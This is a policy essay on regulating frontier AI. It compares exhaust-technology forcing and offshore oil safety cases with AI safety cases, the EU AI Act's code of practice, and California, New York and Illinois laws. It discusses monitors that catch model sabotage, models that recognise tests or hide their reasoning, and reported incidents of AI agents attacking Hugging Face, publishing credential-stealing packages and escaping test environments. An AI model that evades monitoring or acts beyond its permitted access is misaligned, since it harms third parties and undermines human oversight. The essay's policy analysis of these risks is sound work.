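Technology forcing suits AI risks that regulators can measure and several companies can compete to reduce. Suppose a law required a model to withstand 500 hours of attempts by a team of experts to get usable instructions for a biological weapon, and the number of hours rose every year. Developers could choose their own methods, and if one developer met the target, the others could no longer call it impossible. If none did, the regulator could set an interim limit based on the best result so far. It should avoid relaxing the target at the last minute,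 because the most careful developer may already have made its model less useful to meet it, by blocking legitimate questions about biology.

The regulator would also have to vary its tests and check AI models in real use, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, even if nobody designed it to cheat.

Technology forcing is much less promising for controlling an AI system smarter than people. In 1972 the EPA could measure exhaust to a fraction of a gram, and it had one car that met the limits and a device that engineers already understood. Nobody has a comparable measurement for whether such a system would stay under control, or a working example to improve on. Setting a deadline cannot produce either, and companies under pressure to meet one might settle for passing whatever test the regulator had devised.

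Postponing a standard would also be more dangerous for AI than it was for cars. The judges in 1973 expected another year of 1974-level exhaust to do little harm, but another year of releasing uncontrollable AI systems could do a great deal. If nobody can meet a standard for preventing catastrophe, the regulator should block new models until someone can. That threat would be more believable than the one Congress made to carmakers, because developers could keep selling their existing models.

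## Safety cases for offshore oil platforms and for AI

An exhaust limit works because regulators can measure exhaust. When no single measurement can show whether something is safe, a regulator can require the company to argue that it is safe, then look for flaws in the argument. Engineers call the argument and its supporting evidence a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The method became much better known after a disaster in the North Sea. In 2026, OpenAI began writing safety cases for its own models.

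### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On the night of July 6, 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform northeast of Aberdeen, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked out and exploded. The automatic fire pumps had been switched to manual control, and pipelines from other platforms kept feeding the fire. The disaster killed 167 men.

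Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults. But the energy secretary told Parliament that Cullen thought the inspectors had paid too little attention to how the operator, Occidental, managed safety (Hansard, 1990). A worker had died the year before the disaster after a failure in Occidental's system for authorizing maintenance. The company paid a fine, but the system failed again on Piper Alpha. The opposition's spokesman added that the energy department had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations.

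Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Operators would have to write a safety case for each installation, showing that they managed safety adequately, controlled the major hazards, and could shelter and evacuate the crew. Goals would replace most of the old prescriptive rules. Responsibility would move from the energy department to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and no new installation could operate until the HSE had accepted its safety case. This system combines a management-based standard with advance approval.

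### "As low as reasonably practicable"

The operator must show that it has made the risk to workers "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This resembles the ALARA principle for radiation, but British law deliberately favors safety over cost. An operator has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, a test that dates from a 1949 court ruling about a coal mine.

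Suppose a platform has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that would kill 50 people. A new fire wall would halve that chance for the platform's remaining 20 years. The expected number of lives saved is:

50 × (1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × 20 = 0.5

If a life is worth £2 million, the wall's benefit is £1 million. A £4 million wall would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the law doesn't define how large a disproportion must be to count as "gross". If the regulator sets the limit at five times the benefit, the operator has to spend up to £5 million, so it must build the wall.

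The answer depends heavily on the estimated probabilities. If the operator persuaded the regulator that the wall would only reduce the chance of a fire to 1 in 1,100, the spending limit would fall to about £900,000 and the operator could leave the wall out. The regulator therefore needs someone who can check the estimate. HSE also treats a worker's risk of death above roughly 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce.

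### Costs, accidents and production afterward

The new regulations took effect in May 1993. Existing installations could keep operating while HSE assessed them, but they needed an accepted case by the end of November 1995. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found that operators had submitted all 216 cases for existing installations on time.

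By March 1995 HSE's assessors had raised 13 problems that operators had to fix before acceptance and 575 that might prevent acceptance. In a sample of cases, only about 10% of the problems they raised led to tangible safety improvements. The rest led to clearer explanations or more information. HSE argues that the prospect of scrutiny also made companies do more before submitting their cases, which is plausible but hard to measure. One drilling rig's owner withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain after HSE objected that the owner had not shown the risks were tolerable and was not committed to upgrading the rig. The rule was binding in British waters but could not prevent the rig from drilling elsewhere.

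Researchers at Aberdeen University estimated that the regulations would cost the industry £1.2–1.4 billion by the end of 1995, or around £6 million per installation. That was near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast. Managers generally supported the idea but complained about bureaucracy. One manager had to write separate safety cases for installations with identical designs.

The evidence on safety is weaker. HSE added up the operators' own risk estimates for 13 installations and found that planned improvements would reduce expected deaths from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. These figures are calculations rather than accident counts, and HSE acknowledged that the regulations were probably not the only cause. Companies had started making changes immediately after the Piper Alpha fire.

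No platform disaster on that scale has happened in British waters since, but such disasters are rare anyway. If they would otherwise happen once every 25 years on average, there would be about a 22% chance of none in 38 years. A law firm's article in Energy Voice, written thirty years after the disaster, also reports HSE's concern about incidents that came "perilously close" to catastrophe.

British oil output fell by about a fifth in 1989, before Cullen reported. It then rose by more than a quarter between 1993 and 1995, as the new regime came into force, and peaked in 1999. Safety cases clearly did not stall the industry, though they can't be credited with the increase, because companies had planned many of the new fields years earlier.

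### The United States and Deepwater Horizon

American regulators relied mainly on detailed technical rules, while guidance on managing safety was voluntary. One rule required a blowout preventer, a stack of valves designed to seal a well in an emergency. An inspector with a checklist could have confirmed that the Deepwater Horizon rig had one, but it failed to seal BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The blowout killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in history.

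The government stopped deepwater drilling for about five months. It also broke up the responsible agency, which had both regulated safety and collected revenue from oil leases. A rule issued that October made safety management plans compulsory, and a later one required outside audits. But the United States did not adopt the British system. Its regulator approves individual wells under technical rules, without first having to accept an operator's overall safety case.

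The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. This supports the European approach, but not safety cases specifically, because Norway's rules set goals like Britain's but its regulator does not formally accept a safety case for each platform.

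Oil production in the Gulf fell by about a fifth between 2010 and 2013, then passed its 2010 level in 2016. The drilling halt and slower permits probably caused part of the fall, because companies need new wells to replace declining ones. The stall in drilling was temporary, and it followed an accident that happened under the older kind of rules.

### Safety cases as paperwork

In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. Instead, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and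 treated the case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the method itself, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports this conclusion and overlook the rest. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could cause harm instead. In a 2011 paper, she also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases worked better than other approaches.

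One remedy is to have an independent reviewer try to find flaws in the safety case. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found QinetiQ had signed off on the work without properly checking it. An independent reviewer therefore also needs the time, skill and motivation to find mistakes.

Another remedy is eliminative argumentation, a method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. The writers of a safety case list reasons why a claim might be false and become more confident only as evidence rules them out. A reader can then see which doubts remain. This should reduce the bias Leveson describes, but it can't help with a danger that nobody thought to list. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases", an idea that the Ministry of Defence later rejected, according to Feakins and colleagues.

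These criticisms are good reasons not to accept a safety case just because it is long and well organized, but weaker reasons to abandon the method. Companies can also treat a checklist or a test as paperwork, and a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack, whereas Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the argument behind aviation's software standard before they could examine it.

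### What a safety case for an AI model contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. This explanation, called a safety case, needs a claim about a particular use of the model, an argument for the claim and evidence for each step of the argument. It should also state what would void the case, so the developer knows when to stop relying on it.

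Suppose a developer wants its employees to use a new model for programming. The developer claims that the model will not secretly sabotage their work or escape the company's control, arguing that the model is unlikely to try and that monitors would catch it if it did. The four supporting claims below resemble those that Apollo Research, an AI safety group, has agreed to test at OpenAI, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

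| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward sabotage | A review of the training tasks and how the developer scored them | Someone finds that the scoring rewarded cheating |
| The model does not attempt sabotage under pressure | Experts spend weeks trying to provoke it | The model turns out to recognize the tests |
| It has not attempted sabotage in limited use | Logs from a small trial among employees | Someone discovers an attempt that the monitors missed |
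| Monitors would detect an attempt | Monitors catch 95 of 100 attempts that testers stage | The model stops writing out its reasoning, or gains new tools |

If a model has a 2% chance of attempting sabotage and monitors miss 5% of attempts, the chance of an undetected attempt is 1 in 1,000, provided the two risks are unrelated. They may be related, because a model that is very good at hiding its intentions might both pass the tests and evade the monitors. If there is a 1% chance that the model does both, the chance of an undetected attempt is at least 1 in 100. Treating the risks as unrelated is the same mistake as ignoring a flood that could disable both a reactor's main power and its backup.

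### Disputes about the foundations

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think most research on AI safety cases uses the term without enough of the method. It mainly examines whether a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas in older industries a safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of use. The York researchers argue that an aircraft is safe because of how engineers designed it, and not merely because it didn't crash during tests.

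HSE complained that offshore operators had submitted some safety cases for new platforms too late for its comments to change the design much. An AI developer that waits until training is over to write its safety case might have to choose between discarding an expensive model and finding reasons to approve it.

The York researchers outline an alternative that covers two dangers: a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and one that only pretends to share its developer's goals. For each, they present evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring. Their example is better structured, but they assembled it from existing research and did not try it on a real model. Careful development also provides less reassurance about AI than about aircraft, because developers often can't predict how a training decision will affect a model's behavior.

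They also respond to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. A good safety case does this, but Greenblatt is worried about what companies will write in practice, and the Nimrod case gives that worry some support.

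It's unclear how ALARP would apply to the worst AI risks. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of human extinction might count as infinitely bad, and suggest that ALARP helps with this. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost can be disproportionate, so ALARP sets no limit on spending. It works better with a finite figure. If a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and a safeguard reduces its probability by 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit is $50 million. With the same factor of five as in the fire wall example, the developer would have to spend up to $250 million on the safeguard. As with the wall, that figure is justified only if someone can defend the probability estimate.

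### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Requiring documentation at that stage partly addresses the complaint about waiting until deployment. The paper called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

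The guidelines cover containment, monitoring and investigations of misbehavior, among other things. They also provide for recorded dissents and approval from senior leaders, including the head of safety. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called them a good list but doubted that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted the board and technical staff to be able to veto a model.

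By November OpenAI had put part of this into practice. It announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The company acknowledged that these requirements slow releases. In September it had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and reporting its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This shows that the company will sometimes hold back a model, but customers would have disliked those faults too, so the decision is little guide to what it would do with a profitable model whose dangers users couldn't see.

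Outsiders can now examine some of the evidence. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI can't remove a finding from their reports just because it is unfavorable. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors from OpenAI's four partner organizations can't read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Cullen traced the Piper Alpha disaster partly to poor communication, which is hard to discover without talking freely to workers.

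### Staff who can reject a case

OpenAI still decides whether to accept its own safety cases, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. The outside assessors can criticize a case but not reject it, and auditors paid by a developer have a reason to be lenient. A national standard would need a regulator with the legal power to reject safety cases and enough expertise to recognize inadequate ones.

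Britain had to build that expertise. In 1990 the energy secretary said that the government had raised offshore inspectors' pay by 23% because it faced stiff competition for their skills. By March 1995, 16 months after the deadline for submitting cases, HSE had accepted 89 of the 216, fewer than it had planned. Operators could tolerate that pace because their platforms kept running in the meantime. If HSE had made them shut down until it accepted their cases, the backlog would have stalled production.

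An AI regulator would supervise far fewer companies than an offshore regulator does, but each company might submit several new models a year. The regulator would need staff who can tell a convincing test of a monitor from a weak one, and AI companies can pay them much more than a government normally does. Without such staff, officials would have to delay every model or approve arguments they didn't understand, as the FAA did with MCAS.

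## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

Under the AI Act, the European Union can demand access to a frontier developer's models, fine the company and order a model off the market. The act applies to any company that sells in the EU, a market of about 450 million people, wherever the company trains its models. It became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

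### Which models face the safety duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities.

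Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not capable enough to pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The Commission can also add models trained with fewer operations, which would help it cover small but capable models like o1-mini.

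The Act settles one of the disputes that Ball and Ramakrishnan expected lawyers to have, because Recital 111, an explanatory note at the start of the law, counts the computation used to generate artificial training data toward the threshold. Developers have to notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. The Commission is responsible for adjusting the threshold as technology changes, but the threshold was still 10^25 after EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026. As computing gets cheaper, more models will cross it, including some well behind the frontier.

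### The code of practice, step by step

Article 55 requires developers in this tier to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models from theft. The article gives little detail on how to do this, so the Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to draft the safety chapter of a voluntary code. The drafting took nine months.

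The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a management-based standard. A developer that follows it goes through these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that explains how it will assess and limit systemic risks, and approves it at least two weeks before releasing a model.
2. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. The developer also has to look for others and write scenarios for how each harm could happen.
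3. It tests the model, trying to bring out its full abilities, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or just a word such as "moderate".
4. It compares the results with acceptance criteria that it wrote itself, allowing a safety margin. If it judges the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.
5. It has independent outside evaluators test the model too.
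6. It gives the AI Office a report justifying its decision by the day of release, and updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.
7. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on what the model helped to cause:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
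| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned of its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack on July 20, so a report under the code would have been due by July 25, about 12 days after the attack peaked. A company that monitors its models poorly therefore has more time to report after an incident, although the code requires it to keep looking for incidents.

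Developers don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith can submit a short interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials might therefore not see the complete test results until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

### What signing changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign any part of the code.

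Meta, which did not sign the code, must still fulfill the duties in Article 55 and find its own way to show that it does. The Commission has promised signatories a lighter burden and more legal certainty, and says it will focus on checking whether they follow the code. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, so a signatory could complete every step and still lose in court. A company that refuses to sign mostly loses convenience and some goodwill.

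### How far the code goes beyond existing practice

Much of the code resembles what leading developers were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine sets of rules and commitments, including a voluntary pledge that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024. All nine called for a published safety framework, risk assessments and measures to reduce the risks. Those parts of the code probably changed little at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which had published such frameworks before the code existed. A less careful company would have to change more to follow them, and they make it harder for any company to abandon these practices later.

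Other parts go further by requiring signatories to show the AI Office their unredacted frameworks, meet fixed deadlines for incident reports, and assess manipulation, which the American bills that CSIS studied leave out. Signatories must also let some outside evaluators use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

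The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation before release in two cases. The first is when the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second is when the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one and scores no higher on relevant tests. A material increase in risk rules out this second exception, which makes it narrower than the one that helped Boeing update a 1960s aircraft. But a model released before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as the safe earlier model even if it never went through the code's full assessment.

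The requirement for outside evaluation may also be open to legal challenge. CSIS notes that the Act itself does not mandate such evaluation. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that it was an obligation under the Act. If Meta refused to hire evaluators, a court might have to decide whether Article 55 requires them.

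The biggest gap in the code is that developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies test whether their models help novices plan a biological attack. One company refuses to release a model that doubles the novices' success rate, while the other tolerates a tenfold increase. Both could follow the code's procedure if their limits are measurable and justified. The AI Office could reject the second company's reasoning and demand more safeguards, but it would have no official number to cite, whereas the FAA can cite its limit of one failure in a billion hours.

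The code is more specific about theft. A developer must plan for attackers comparable to ten professional hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. It does not automatically have to plan for a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more.

Developers also have to use "state of the art" methods, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. If one company invents a better test for dangerous abilities, others may have to adopt it, so the standard can rise without a new law. The requirement could also discourage invention, as the early exhaust laws did, because a company that develops a more expensive test may have to run it on every model. Each company also still chooses its own limit, even when the methods improve.

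### The gap in incident reporting

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* found that the duty to report serious incidents relies on a definition written for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the Act after ChatGPT appeared, but never adapted the definition. Under it, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

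The attack on Hugging Face doesn't clearly fit any of these. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage. The Commission's guidelines and the code both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither document binds companies or courts.

It is also unclear how the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the prototype that led the attack was not for sale. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the company released it on July 9, during the incident. The institute argues that Sol's involvement was enough to require a report covering both models. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

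OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suspects that legal uncertainty is at least partly responsible, but we can't tell from outside whether OpenAI read the definition narrowly or had another reason.

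The institute wants the AI Office to state clearly that attacks by a model count and to require reports of some near misses. It also suggests protecting companies that report from sanctions, as aviation authorities do. The AI Office could easily make the first change in new guidelines. But guidelines can't settle the matter if a company challenges them, so legislators would do better to correct the definition in the Act.

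### Enforcement so far

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum is €600 million, or about 11 days of sales. A developer might accept that fine to release a model earlier, but it could not avoid a recall by paying.

The office began with few people to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is more than four times the number of offshore field inspectors Britain had before Piper Alpha, but the unit covers developers around the world.

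In late August the office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The most advanced developers had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others had to explain why they had not published summaries of their training data.

The office then turned to the summer's incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models broke into three organizations during security tests, after a testing partner mistakenly gave them real internet access. Anthropic and OpenAI both volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office sent more questions on November 6. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had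 received incident reports but lacked a full picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission had not yet fined anyone or restricted a model.

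Any case would have to deal with the Act's research exemption, which some lawyers think covers models in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the EU would not apply the rules during tests, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the office can act only after containment has failed. Bloomberg's sources suggest the broader argument that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission wins with that argument, it will have much more influence over what developers do before release.

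Politics may also limit enforcement. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Recalling a popular model would also anger European businesses that depend on it, so a recall, the most drastic threat, is the hardest to believe, as with American carmakers.

### Whether the rules have delayed releases

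Europeans have sometimes received AI products late, but the best-known delays came from laws other than the AI Act. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month in 2023. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in 2024 after Ireland's privacy regulator objected to its plans to train on users' posts. Apple withheld AI features from European iPhones the same year, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. All three cases came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

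No comparable delay is clearly due to those duties. CSIS reports that a more recent restriction, a US export order on June 12, 2026, blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The evidence on the EU duties is limited because enforcement is only four months old and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission also declined in September to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

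The code could cause modest delays because it treats 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. A developer that would otherwise have tested for one week might release its model three weeks later. If the developer prefers to launch everywhere at once, the release would also be delayed in the United States.

### Why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run medical devices. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline.

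The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets general requirements, such as for accuracy, data quality and human oversight, and leaves the details to European standards bodies. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline. The Commission's own guidance was also unfinished. A 2025 document published by the Council of the EU listed guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and on how to meet the requirements, as still in preparation.

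Postponement was reasonable because, without standards or guidance, companies would have had to guess what the law required. But it came so late that careful companies had already spent money preparing for August, while those that had waited saved theirs. The judges in the exhaust case worried about the same unfairness to Ford. Companies may now expect the EU to postpone the next deadline too.

Drafting the code went much faster than the standards committees' work, partly because the code covered fewer companies and a narrower set of risks. The code also lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the hardest question. A standard that inspectors can use to pass or fail a product has to specify that level. Because AI changes quickly, it makes sense to put the basic duties in law and the technical details in a document that officials can revise within months. The definition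 of a serious incident belongs in the law, because a company can ignore a correction that appears only in guidance.

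## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Like the EU's code, the American state laws let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and the states can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework. So far only California's law is in force.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm, so a court could have found a model too dangerous even if the developer had followed its own plan.

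Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom also warned that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Other critics thought the threshold might eventually cover routine models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

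Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, tried again with SB 53. An earlier version would have required outside audits starting in 2030, giving the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final version dropped the audit requirement. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

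### Which companies and which harms

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would therefore take:

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26

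That is just over the threshold. California also counts fine-tuning and other later modifications toward it, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages.

The heaviest duties, including the safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts small companies, but also a startup that has raised $10 billion and has almost no revenue. In California, such a startup would still have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents.

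The frameworks must address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the harm must come from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. If a model helped a thousand criminals steal $2 million each, the damage would reach $2 billion, but the thefts might not count as one incident.

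New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had different definitions and penalties. IAPP's *The new frontier* recounts how an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. Illinois followed the same template in SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main differences are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
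|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | July 6, 2026 |
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

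California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, Illinois will also require companies to file basic disclosures and will ban false statements about catastrophic risk. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the state's incident reporting starts in 2028, while a brief from the technology vendor Carahsoft says 2027.

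The shared definitions weaken one of the main arguments for federal preemption, that states are creating a patchwork of incompatible rules. A developer could write one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours.

### The incident that fell outside the law

OpenAI learned of its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack on July 20. A 15-day reporting deadline starting that day would have fallen on August 4, and a 72-hour deadline on July 23. But Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, an omission Wiener called a mistake.

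Most of the incidents SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A prosecutor might argue that the July attack met those conditions. OpenAI could reply that it did not, since the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Like the EU's definition, SB 53's works worst for incidents that are serious warnings but cause little harm.

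SB 53 is stronger on models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. This requirement could have covered the unreleased prototype that led the attack, although the state would have received OpenAI's own assessment of the danger.

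### A standard the company writes itself

These laws are management-based standards that prescribe very little content. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures it requires. Developers must explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company that omits a safeguard breaks the rules, and can be fined, only if it had promised that safeguard.

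Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every model for four weeks, and another promises "appropriate" testing. Both then test a new model for two weeks. The first has violated its framework and the second probably hasn't, though both gave the public the same protection. The first company would then have a good reason to make its next framework vaguer.

Companies have some reasons to promise more, since a strong framework may reassure customers and help recruit researchers who care about safety. The laws also list topics that every framework must address. But a company can change its promises without state approval in California or New York. In California, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes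 a similar duty in New York.

Illinois's audits will make it harder for a company to secretly ignore its framework. Auditors will give their full reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the public will see redacted summaries. But the auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so one that promised only "appropriate" testing should pass easily. Audits might encourage vagueness, because they make a precise promise more likely to lead to a fine.

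The fines are also small. A $1 million fine equals about 18 hours of sales for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and about 10 minutes for one with $50 billion. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but it is unclear what counts as a single violation.

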